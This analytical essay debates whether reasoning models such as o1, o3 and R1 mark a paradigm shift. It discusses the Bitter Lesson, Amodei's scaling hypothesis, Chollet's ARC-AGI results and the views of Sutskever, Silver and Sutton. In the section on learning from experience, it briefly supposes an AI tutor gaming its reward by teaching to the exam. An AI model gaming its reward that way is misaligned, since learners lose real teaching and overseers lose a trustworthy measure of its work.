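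R1-Zero did not use all of these earlier methods. In its first paper on R1, DeepSeek listed both step-by-step reward models and AlphaGo-style tree search among its unsuccessful attempts. R1-Zero kept the policy gradient, the chain of thought and the check on the final answer. This makes the system look even less novel, but it also means that an expert who followed the literature closely and tried to combine its best results might well have built something more complicated that worked less well.

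### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the general argument for expecting simple methods to win. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, reviewed seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. He found that building in such knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off. In 1997, a chess program based on massive search defeated Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same pattern appeared in Go twenty years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision.

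In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton named learning and search as two methods that seem to scale without limit. By 2023, language model developers had scaled learning enormously but had done comparatively little with search. On this reading, o1 and its successors filled an obvious gap that Sutton had pointed to five years earlier.

Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" identified search and learning as methods that improve with more computation, but it gave much less guidance on how a language model could search. A chess program can list every legal move and recognise checkmate, whereas a model writing an essay or a proof has an enormous number of possible next sentences and often no reliable sign that a line of thought is going well. Reasoning models also don't search the way the 1997 chess program Deep Blue did. They write a single chain of thought, in which they may try an approach, abandon it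 and try another. Calling this search is reasonable, but it uses the word loosely and makes Sutton's prediction look more specific than it was. Reinforcement learning fits his categories more easily. Because it and pretraining are both forms of learning, those categories give no reason to treat the move from pretraining to reinforcement learning as a break.

### The Big Blob of Compute

Amodei has defended a similar view for years, under the name "the Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he had held it since 2017 and had seen little that contradicted it. It holds that clever new techniques matter very little and that only a few things matter a lot:

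- the amount of raw compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- an objective that can keep scaling
- two conditions that keep the computation numerically stable

Next-word prediction is one suitable training objective, and reinforcement learning towards a goal is another. Amodei said that reinforcement learning is "actually just the same" as pretraining in how it scales. He said Anthropic had seen the logarithmic gains that other companies reported, not only on mathematics contests but on a wide variety of other tasks.

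Amodei also expected breadth of training to matter for reinforcement learning as it had for pretraining. GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did not generalise well to other text, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and did generalise well. Developers had likewise begun reinforcement learning with mathematics contests, then moved to code, and were now adding many other tasks. Patel pointed out that nobody had published a scaling law for reinforcement learning comparable to those for pretraining, and Amodei's evidence from inside Anthropic was not public either.

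Amodei was speaking after reinforcement learning had succeeded, so he might have adjusted the hypothesis to fit. But he had also described it to Patel in August 2023, a year before o1, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. Both versions include the objective as something developers could vary, and in 2023 he gave reinforcement learning and next-word prediction as examples. The lists otherwise differ somewhat. In 2023 he listed the factors from memory and could not recall the seventh. He named the number of parameters and the fit between a network's architecture and its data instead of the length of training. He had not published the original document, and its date is uncertain. In 2026 he placed it in 2017 but also said that GPT-1, which OpenAI released in June 2018, had just come out.

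In the 2023 interview, Amodei also gave a reason why reinforcement learning came second. He recalled that in 2020, after seeing GPT-3, he had wondered whether developers should do as much reinforcement learning as pretraining. More pretraining then kept working for longer than he had expected. It was also more convenient, because the text already contains the next word the model has to predict, whereas someone has to design the reward for reinforcement learning. By this account, developers knew about reinforcement learning but postponed it while the easier method still worked.

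All of this is consistent with Amodei's description of a paradigm shift in January 2025, which referred to what developers were scaling. In the terms of his hypothesis, they had added a second objective and left the other factors unchanged. He could expect more compute to improve results on any suitable objective and still think that which objective developers spent on mattered for a company's budget or for export controls.

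The hypothesis is hard to refute, though. Amodei said in 2023 that his seven factors could as well be five or nine. When Patel asked whether he was underrating the transformer, the network design behind almost all modern language models, Amodei replied that it fitted the hypothesis because it removed an obstacle: older designs had trouble using information from far back in a text, so they could not use compute effectively. But almost any successful invention removes some obstacle, so if the transformer does not count as a counterexample, it is hard to think of an invention that would.

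### How coarsely to describe a method

A general weakness of the claim that reasoning models contain nothing new is that it can rest on a description broad enough to fit almost any model. Described as "a neural network trained on a scalable objective", o1 resembles every large model before it and probably most of those to come. *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on the difficulty of alignment, discusses a possible future AI that uses brain-like learning algorithms nobody has yet invented. Such a system would still be machine learning, but the essay points out that machine learning "is a very big category" and that the differences within it are hugely important.

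It is just as easy to describe methods too finely. In enough detail, every paper's method is new, and even removing a term from GRPO's formula would count as starting a paradigm. It is sensible to choose the level of detail for a reason, before looking at the case.

Christiano wanted to know whether researchers could usefully work on alignment before anyone had built AGI. They could start at once if AGI would come from methods like those of 2016, but much of their work might turn out to be irrelevant if it depended on some unknown insight into intelligence. For that purpose it makes sense to ignore differences in architecture, and even the difference between pretraining and RLVR, as long as the same alignment problems remain. Reasoning models are prosaic by this standard. It takes a large change in method to fall outside the category, but an AI designed from a deep theory of how intelligence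 works would do so.

The same level of detail is too coarse for someone who has to decide how many chips to buy for training, or estimate how much a difficult question will cost to answer, because they need to know about the change that Christiano's standard leaves out. The familiar-methods view is therefore well supported as a claim about ideas, but it does not justify treating 2025 as a continuation of 2023 in every respect.

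### Whether self-correction was an unknown unknown

Even if the algorithms were old, running them at scale could have met the second part of Christiano's definition by producing something nobody had thought of. The best candidate is R1-Zero's long, self-correcting reasoning, which DeepSeek did not directly reward.

Many well-placed people, including Lightman, were surprised. Brown recalled that the o1 team had been discussing how to give the model such abilities when it began to develop them on its own.

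Outsiders who tried to reconstruct o1 in late 2024 mostly guessed that it used something more elaborate than a reward for correct answers. Sasha Rush, a computer scientist who surveyed the possibilities in a talk with Daniel Ritter, thought some kind of step-by-step reward was the most likely explanation. Gwern Branwen suggested that OpenAI might be manufacturing the self-corrections by inserting a phrase such as "wait, that's wrong" into a faulty chain of thought and continuing the chain until it reached the right answer. In January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1, *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* still proposed extending STaR's loop so that models would learn reasoning strategies as well as individual solutions.

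A clear public prediction that outcome rewards would be enough is hard to find. Amodei came fairly close in 2023. He said models had no broad ability to correct their errors or carry out extended tasks, and he guessed that reinforcement learning would become important once models had to act over long periods and learn the consequences only later. But he did not say that the same training would teach models to correct their errors. *STaR* had shown that rewarding correct answers improves short explanations, a more modest result than getting a model to stop in the middle of a problem and start again.

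The surprise was real, but "unknown unknown" is too strong a term for it. An unknown unknown is a question nobody has thought to ask, and people had been asking this one for years. Amodei had named the missing ability, Wei had explained why models learn it poorly from ordinary text, and Rush, Branwen and others had proposed ways to produce it. They did not know which method would work, and the one that did was simpler than most of them expected. Christiano had allowed for this kind of discovery when he wrote that the builders of prosaic AGI would learn which approach works.

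## The view that o3 was a different kind of system

François Chollet, an AI researcher known for the programming library Keras, classifies AI systems by how they handle tasks unlike anything in their training, not by how much a developer spends on reinforcement learning or how old the learning rule is. He thought the language models of 2020 to 2023 could hardly handle such tasks. When o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, did well on his test of unfamiliar tasks in December 2024, he put it in a different category from those models, although an OpenAI researcher still described it as a language model.

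### The ARC-AGI puzzles

In 2019, Chollet defined artificial general intelligence as a system that efficiently acquires new skills and solves problems it was not designed or trained to solve. He published a set of 1,000 puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, as a first attempt to measure this. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, usually three, and the same rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair. The solver gets two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to keep the largest shape and erase the others.

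Each puzzle follows a different rule, so practicing on one should not reveal the rule for another. The rules require only ideas that children have by about age four, such as objects and counting. Two people who tried the private test puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

The puzzles were much harder for computers. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored 20% by brute force, trying combinations of simple operations until one reproduced the example pairs. No entry based on deep learning got above 1%, and GPT-3 scored 0% on the public puzzles. By early 2024 the best score was still only 33%. Chollet and his co-authors concluded that progress towards general intelligence had stalled while models grew larger and memorized more.

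They acknowledged a weakness in the test. Between them, the 2020 entries had solved 49% of the private puzzles, all by some form of brute-force search. A high score could therefore come partly from crude search, and slow progress on the puzzles was not a pure measure of slow progress in AI.

### What Chollet expected in 2024

In June 2024, Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize, a competition that offered $600,000 to the first team to reach 85%. At a conference that August, Chollet argued that language models could not scale to general intelligence. He said that a conventional model relates each new situation to situations from its training, and that its parameters are frozen after training, so it cannot recombine what it has learned for a truly new task.

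Two techniques that got around this did well in the competition. Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the example pairs, and had the model debug the most promising ones. This system scored 43%, whereas GPT-4o scored 5% when asked directly. Other teams used test-time training, where they briefly trained the model on each puzzle's example pairs, producing a slightly different model for every puzzle. The winning team scored 53.5% this way.

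Chollet and colleagues forecast that every leading AI system would adopt program search or closely related techniques within 12 to 24 months. They warned that scores would then mean little unless reported with a compute budget. They estimated that a system like Greenblatt's could reach 85% if it tried about 100 million programs per puzzle, which would cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles. Their report was current as of December 5, 2024, about two weeks before OpenAI announced o3, although the final version dates from January 2025.

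### The o3 result

OpenAI let ARC Prize test an early version of o3, called o3-preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives results for both o3-preview and the version OpenAI released in April 2025. All the scores below are on the same 100 "semi-private" puzzles, which ARC Prize has never published but has shown to commercial models during testing.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 score |
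|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% |
| o1-preview | 18% |
| GPT-4o with Greenblatt's program search | 43% |
| o3-preview, low compute | 76% |
| o3-preview, high compute | 88% |
| Released o3, low setting | 41% |
| Released o3, medium setting | 53% |

OpenAI said it included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in o3-preview's training. The model may not have seen the test puzzles, since 800 of the 1,000 puzzles are public, and ARC Prize intends the public training puzzles for learning the format. But this training makes it harder to compare o3-preview fairly with GPT-4o. The released o3, which OpenAI did not train directly on the puzzles, scored much lower. It was also a different model, tuned for chat and with less inference-time compute available, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the drop came from the training data.

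Even the released o3 did much better than o1-preview. ARC Prize observed that systems using a single chain of thought usually scored no more than about 30%, and doubted that larger base models or ordinary chains of thought could easily explain the improvement.

The o1-preview result weakens the case for drawing the line between conventional language models and reasoning models. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1-preview to reason at length, but it scored only four points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a conventional model. On the public evaluation puzzles, the two tied at 21%. The large jump came later, between one reasoning model and the next. Either o3 contained something that o1-preview lacked, or the same approach began to work on these puzzles once OpenAI had scaled it far enough.

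### Whether o3 searched for programs

Chollet favored an explanation based on "test-time adaptation", in which a system changes its own state to suit the task. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path*, he regarded 2024 as the year when AI research turned to such methods. He included both program search and "chain-of-thought synthesis", his term for what o3 did. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) write in *ARC Prize 2025* that a chain of thought can be read as a natural-language program that turns one internal state of the model into another. On this reading, o3 searches for a chain of thought that solves the puzzle, much as Greenblatt's system searched for a Python program.

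"Search" could mean two things here. Separate software might generate many partial chains of thought, score them with an evaluator, and continue the best ones, as AlphaGo did with moves. Or the model might search only in the loose sense of trying one idea after another within a single chain of thought.

OpenAI's statements fit ordinary text generation better. Its researcher Nat McAleese said that the o-series models were still "just" large language models but with true reinforcement learning, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* reports. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an OpenAI paper, compares o3 with o1-ioi, a version of o1 for programming contests that depended on hand-designed test-time procedures. For o3, the researchers left these procedures out and relied on further reinforcement learning. On Codeforces,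 a programming contest site, o1-ioi was rated 2214 (98th percentile of competitors) and o3 was rated 2724 (99.8th percentile).

The same paper describes a strategy that o3 developed in training. When a fast program was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a slow but simple one and compared their outputs. This is test-time adaptation in Chollet's sense, but o3 did it within its own reasoning, without a separate search procedure to trigger it.

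When ARC Prize tested o3-preview, the model probably ran with some additional software. At the high setting, it made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and wrote about 43 million words in the process, so something had to choose which answers to submit. A vote would have been enough. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* notes that the Codeforces rating OpenAI announced in December 2024, 2727, came from a consensus vote over an undisclosed number of answers. Voting compares finished answers and does not steer the reasoning that leads to them. The evidence therefore better supports ordinary generation, perhaps with a vote at the end, but OpenAI has not described the ARC test in enough detail to confirm this. ARC Prize called its ideas about how o3 works speculative.

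Chollet's classification could still hold, because it depends on what a system can do. If o3 could solve unfamiliar puzzles and GPT-4o could not, that was an important difference however o3 did it. But if any chain of thought is a program, the boundary is much less clear. PaLM would have been writing programs already in 2022, when Wei and colleagues prompted it with worked examples, and o3's longer and better programs would differ only in degree. Unless OpenAI used test-time training without saying so, o3's parameters also stayed frozen while it worked, which Chollet and colleagues had described as a feature of the older paradigm.

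Reasoning length does not separate one kind of system from another either. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode of the same model family that reasons for longer, used 138,000. It would be odd to call them different kinds of system because one used about 1,400 times as many tokens.

### Whether o3 refuted the earlier prediction

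If o3 was a language model, then a language model passed the 85% mark four months after Chollet had argued that such models could not scale to general intelligence, although it did so outside the competition, whose rules limited compute and required open code. This result would badly damage his argument that language models cannot adapt to new tasks. It would not refute his conclusion, since he did not regard a high score as proof of general intelligence. If o3 was a different kind of system, his argument is unaffected, and o3 even confirms the forecast that leading systems would adopt test-time search.

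The disagreement is therefore partly about a label, which Chollet applied after seeing the score. Other classifications in this dispute have the same problem. It helps to restate his expectations without the term "language model".

He correctly expected that more pretraining alone would not be enough. Despite its extra pretraining, GPT-4.5 scored only about 10% on ARC-AGI-1. He also expected that a system would have to adapt to each puzzle while working on it, and o3's results fit this if trying out ideas in a chain of thought counts as adapting. He was less accurate about the form this would take. The techniques that the 2024 report described in detail ran programs on a computer or retrained the model for each puzzle. The phrase "closely related test-time search techniques" does cover a model that only writes text, but it is broad enough to cover many other methods too.

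Chollet's opinion of such models also rose considerably. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that reasoning systems had shown "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to deal with new problems. They ranked the invention and scaling of chain-of-thought synthesis alongside that of transformers. They still thought new ideas were necessary, such as a way to separate reasoning from knowledge.

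### ARC-AGI-2 and refinement loops

In March 2025, ARC Prize introduced ARC-AGI-2, which kept the earlier test's format but used puzzles that combine several rules. At least two members of the public had solved each puzzle without training. GPT-4.5 scored 0%, and the released version of o3 scored 1.9% at its low setting and 2.9% at medium.

On the older puzzles, o3 looked like a new kind of system, but on slightly harder ones it performed almost the same as the models it had supposedly surpassed. This is a serious problem for classifying systems by ability. The ability to handle unfamiliar tasks seems to come in degrees, and how sharp the break looks depends on how hard the test is.

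By the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2. Poetiq, an outside company, then built a "harness", software that calls the model repeatedly and has it improve its solutions. This raised the score to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. *ARC Prize 2025* calls such a procedure a refinement loop, in which the system makes a candidate solution, gets feedback on it, changes it, and repeats. The report uses the term for evolving Python programs, for test-time training, and for chains of thought that a verifier checks. The term defines Chollet's category more clearly than "adaptation" did, but it also groups o3-style reasoning with methods that work very differently.

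One of these was the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its answer. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where it beat the released o3 at its medium setting. This supports Chollet's view that size is not the most important factor in solving these puzzles. It also suggests that a system can do well on them without being able to do much else, which makes them a doubtful basis for classifying general-purpose models.

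Familiarity with the puzzles may also have raised the scores of commercial models. During testing, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched the numbers in a puzzle to ARC's colors, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colors. Chollet and colleagues inferred that the model had seen plenty of ARC data in training, but they could not say how much this helped.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the scores of late 2026

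ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games that have no instructions. The player has to find out by acting what the controls do and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the scoring. If a strong human player finishes a level in h actions and the AI needs a, the AI's score for the level is

(h / a)²

The test squares the ratio of the human's actions to the AI's, so an AI that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. This makes an inefficient player look worse than a simple count of finished levels would. When ARC Prize (2026) launched the test in March, humans scored 100% and the best AI models scored 0.26%.

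The scores then rose quickly, partly because the software around the models changed. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning between moves and compress long histories. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet said that general-purpose settings available to every customer were fair, but software made for the benchmark was not. ARC Prize now publishes results both with its standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it selects, and with a "provider adapter" that preserves its reasoning.

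The table combines ARC Prize's official results with the standard-harness scores that Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Gemini 4 Argon's score nearly doubled with the adapter, and GPT-4o's had earlier risen from 5% to 43% with Greenblatt's program search. A classification by ability therefore has to apply to a whole system, including its memory and the software that runs it, and the same model can belong to different categories when it is used in different systems.

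Chollet's description of reasoning as writing programs has held up better than the idea that o3 was a sharp break from earlier models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. The model used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

Models have also managed unfamiliar tasks without test-time training, the technique that Chollet and his co-authors expected to matter most for such tasks. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry built on an openly available language model. The entry learns each game only from its context and from files in which it records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, and the entry still reached 75.56%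 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard.

ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether systems can create new ideas as well as apply known ones.

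## The view that fundamental ideas are still missing

Some researchers accept that reasoning models are useful, and even that they introduced a new way to use compute, but think the change that matters has not happened yet. They disagree about what the reinforcement learning of 2024 and 2025 lacks. Their suggestions include the human ability to generalise, learning that continues after release, a model of the physical world, and explicit symbols and rules.

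### Sutskever and human-like generalisation

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist before starting the company Safe Superintelligence in 2024. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that AI had gone through an age of research from about 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. The field was now returning to research, "just with big computers". He said another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything.

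Sutskever saw o1 as more than scaling. He mentioned it alongside the transformer and AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that ran on two graphics processors, as ideas that had not needed the largest computers of their day. He agreed with Amodei that developers had gone from scaling pretraining to scaling reinforcement learning, but doubted that this was the most productive use of their compute. He said that with the method behind o1 and R1, a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it submits a solution, and it learns nothing until that solution is scored.

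A value function could help. This is a learned estimate, made partway through a task, of how well the task will turn out. If a chess program's estimated chance of winning rises from 50% to 70% after it captures a piece, temporal difference learning, a method Richard Sutton invented, uses that rise to reinforce the capture immediately. Sutton explained the principle to Patel in *Richard Sutton*. R1-Zero trained without a value function.

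Sutskever expected value functions to become more common, but thought they would only save compute, because anything done with them could also be done without them, more slowly. The problem he considered fundamental is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thought that models resemble the first, only more so. R1-Zero generated 5.3 million answers during training. A student who made one attempt every ten minutes, eight hours a day, would need about 300 years to produce as many.

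The choice of training tasks may add to the problem. Sutskever suspected that companies base their reinforcement learning tasks partly on the benchmarks they want to do well on, which would make high scores a poor guide to performance on ordinary work. He gave the example of a model that fixes a bug but introduces a second one, then brings back the first when the user complains.

If Sutskever is right, more RLVR improves the skills a model practises without making it better at learning. Amodei expects training on a wide enough variety of tasks to solve this problem. A developer could test this by leaving one field out of reinforcement learning and checking whether more training in other fields improves the model's results in the omitted one.

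Sutskever inferred that people have a better way of learning from how recently some human skills arose. He cited a point by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, that young people learn to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever said inherited vision might explain that, since he could already recognise cars well at five. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, so people who learn them quickly may just have "better machine learning, period". This is plausible but far from certain, because mathematics could draw on much older abilities, such as a sense of space. Sutskever also acknowledged that neurons might do more computation than people think.

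He had ideas about how to close the gap but would not discuss them in public. He also had a stake in the argument, because his company had raised $3 billion to pursue a different technical approach from its larger rivals. He predicted that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", and that a system that learns as well as a person would arrive in 5 to 20 years, or between about 2030 and 2045. The first prediction is hard to test, since he also expected the models to keep improving and the companies to earn enormous revenue. The clearest evidence against him would be a model that received more training of the existing kind and could then learn an unfamiliar profession with about as much practice as a person needs.

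### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Sutton think the problem lies in the data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they divide recent AI into an era of simulation, when programs mastered games; an era of human data, when language models learned from text; and a coming era of experience. They call these dominant paradigms, so they use "paradigm" to mean the source of what a system learns from.

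"Welcome to the Era of Experience," a 2025 paper by David Silver and Richard Sutton, argues that good human data is running out and cannot contain theorems nobody has proved. An agent that acts and observes the results produces new data, which improves as the agent does. The paper's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then generated 100 million more by working with software that checks each step.

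Silver and Sutton also cited DeepSeek's work as a sign that the new era may have begun, but R1-Zero only partly met their criteria. They want agents that learn from one continuous stream of experience, act through computers or instruments, and find more efficient ways of thinking than human language. R1-Zero handled each problem separately, only wrote text, and reasoned in human language.

Silver and Sutton object to rewards that depend on an expert's judgement of an action before its results are known. An expert can assess a cake recipe by reading it, but someone who eats the cake knows more. RLVR's rewards only partly avoid this problem. Running a program against test cases measures what the program does, whereas comparing a mathematical answer with a reference requires someone to have the answer already. More exercises of this kind would not teach a health assistant whether its advice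 worked, but months of data on a user's heart rate and sleep might. Such measurements can mislead too, since a language tutor rewarded for exam results may just teach to the exam. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest using feedback from users to adjust the reward as the agent learns.

They believe today's technology is a sufficient foundation "with appropriately chosen algorithms", and they don't think anyone has to discover a new theory of intelligence first. The ideas they consider neglected are mostly old ones from reinforcement learning, such as value functions, exploration and learned models of the world. Someone who regards R1 as a familiar method at larger scale could agree with most of this and disagree only about which familiar methods to scale next. The argument would look much weaker if agents that learned for years from real-world results failed to overtake models trained only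 on human text and checkable exercises.

### Learning after release

Speaking for himself, Sutton is more critical of language models. He told Patel that they have no goal, because predicting the next token doesn't influence what that token will be. Patel replied that a model that had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton conceded that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but he set mathematics apart as "more like standard planning", since it doesn't require learning how the physical world behaves. His objection about goals therefore applies much less to models trained with RLVR than to base models.

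He also considers language models a bad starting point for learning from experience. In his view, researchers who begin with human knowledge get locked into it and lose to those who use more scalable methods. He pointed to AlphaZero, which, like AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. But Go is a favourable case because one side wins every game of self-play, so even random play gives the program something to learn from. A network with random parameters would practically never write a correct proof, so without human text it would have no successes to learn from.

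In 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company called Oak Lab. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton's main complaint is that a language model's weights, or parameters, "never change" after its release. He and Javed start from the premise that the world is so much more complex than any agent that no training can cover everything in advance, which they call the big world hypothesis. An assistant has to learn the habits of the particular people it works with, which more RLVR before release cannot teach it. Sonya Huang, one of the hosts, objected that models already remember facts about their users and learn from context. Javed agreed that context changes what a model does but thought the weights also had to change.

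Updating the weights after every conversation causes what researchers call catastrophic forgetting, in which training on one new example damages what the network already knew. Javed said that Cursor, a code editor, avoids this by collecting data from many users before it updates its autocomplete model. That doesn't help someone who wants to teach their own copy something specific. Sutton proposes two remedies:

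- Each weight gets its own learning rate, which the system also learns, so that most weights hardly move when a new example comes in.
- The network keeps gaining new units with random weights, which give it fresh material for learning new things.

Javed added that developers would have to train a new model with these methods from the beginning, because they could not just apply them to an existing one.

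Sutton's insistence on changing weights goes further than his paper with Silver, which states in a footnote that a reinforcement learning algorithm may adapt "by any means", including in context. By that definition, Frieder's entry for ARC-AGI-3 was already learning from experience through the notes it kept. A short game is much easier to summarise in notes than a job that lasts for years. But Sutton's main objection would be hard to maintain if a model with fixed weights, using only its notes, improved as much as a new employee does over several months in one workplace.

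Sutton was more conciliatory in 2026. He said prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and Sequoia Capital reports his estimate that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. His emphasis has changed more than his position, since he and Javed still want to build something new. Silver has also left DeepMind to pursue the idea. According to *Era of Experience* (2026), his company, Ineffable Intelligence, reportedly raised around $1 billion in its first round.

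### World models and symbols

Sutton also said that no AI system had learned a model of its world and then planned with it. This is too strong, because MuZero, another of Silver's programs, learned a model of each game it played and used it to plan. Javed immediately narrowed the statement to systems that discover their own abstractions. People planning a trip, for example, think about a flight between cities, not each movement along the way.

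GPT-6 Astra comes close to meeting even the narrower standard with the rules and planning shorthand it devised for the ARC-AGI-3 games. These games are far simpler than the physical world, but the model's performance on them is a counterexample to the idea that reasoning models can plan only when someone has given them the rules.

LeCun has argued for years that AI should learn from video and other sensory data to predict, in an abstract form, what will happen after an action. Reinforcement learning on text problems supplies no such data. In March 2025, the AI research society AAAI published a similar argument about robots in a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). According to its chapter on robots, a system that only reads text or watches video cannot learn how to act, and text leaves out much of the common sense that people take for granted. The chapter also finds no intrinsic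 obstacle so far to robots with human-level abilities. If a model trained mainly on text could run a robot in an unfamiliar house after little practice, that would be strong evidence against LeCun's view.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long held that neural networks need to work with explicit symbols and rules. RLVR does not guarantee that each step in a model's reasoning follows from the one before. AAAI's report likewise distinguishes plausible reasoning from formal reasoning with guarantees. In a survey for the report, 61.8% of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that human-level reasoning would require at least 50% symbolic techniques, though it is unclear what half of a system means here. Only 37.4% thought that a process needed guaranteed correctness to count as reasoning.

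Marcus's view is hard to test because a reasoning model that runs Python or a proof checker already combines a neural network with symbolic software, so he can count its successes in his favour. A network that reasoned reliably over very long problems without such tools would be better evidence against him.

### What the AAAI survey asked

The survey is also the usual evidence that most researchers share these doubts. AAAI found that 76% of respondents considered "scaling up current AI approaches" unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported this as a result about large language models. But "current AI approaches" is a broader term, and respondents could have taken it to mean pretraining alone or to include reinforcement learning and inference-time compute.

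The report's panel of 24 researchers, who worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, knew about reasoning models. Their chapter on reasoning mentions "large reasoning models" and cites DeepSeek's first paper on R1. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* says the panel still saw fundamental shortcomings despite progress in test-time methods, including weak long-term planning and an inability to learn continuously. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, was also thinking of reasoning models when he commented on the survey. Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* quotes his opinion that test-time compute is "unlikely to be a silver bullet". The other respondents, who answered within about six months of o1's release, may have had either meaning in mind.

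The sample is also smaller and more academic than the headlines suggest. The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly at universities and 19% in corporate research. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, with slightly over 55% choosing reasoning and 31% choosing robots and other embodied AI. The 76% is therefore probably a share of those who chose AGI. If that topic was as popular as embodied AI, about 147 people answered and about 112 of them were doubtful. Doubt about scaling also doesn't imply that a fundamental idea is missing, since someone could expect developers to run out of money or data first.

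### Proofs and training methods in 2026

The strongest evidence against the view has since come from mathematics. During 2026, models descended from the first reasoning models proved major open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis in November. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859, so no model could have practised on the solution. A system that can do this bears little resemblance to Sutskever's first student, who is good at what he has rehearsed and mediocre elsewhere.

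Sutskever could reply that mathematics is the subject in which developers can most easily give a model unlimited practice, and that a proof doesn't show how much practice its author needed. That is a fair defence of his claim that people learn more efficiently than models. It supports his prediction that current methods will stop yielding progress less well, because a company that can afford enough training can still get very far with inefficient learning. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also doesn't, by itself, show how a model learned to find it. If the developers had discovered a new method of learning, the result would support Sutskever's call for more research.

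The proofs fit Silver and Sutton's prediction that systems learning from their own attempts would find theorems that human data does not contain. Sutton had also exempted mathematics from his criticism in September 2025, before any of these results. His reason, which he repeated to Sequoia Capital in 2026, was that in a formal proof language such as Lean, everyone knows in advance what each operation does, while in most of life an agent has to find out. The proofs don't contradict his position, but the exemption now covers some of the most difficult intellectual work people have attempted.

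The other side's best evidence is a test that Epoch AI reported in October 2026. Two models had to invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%. Researchers have to find good training methods by trying things, seeing what happens and revising their ideas, because nobody can derive such methods from known rules as a mathematician derives a theorem. Silver and Sutton emphasise this kind of learning. However, two models and one method are a small sample, and most people could not have matched the human researchers either.

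This test is more relevant to Sutskever's view than the proofs are, because the idea he is looking for is a training method. If later models matched human researchers on such tasks, they might find the missing idea themselves, even if he is right that their training lacked it.

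## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

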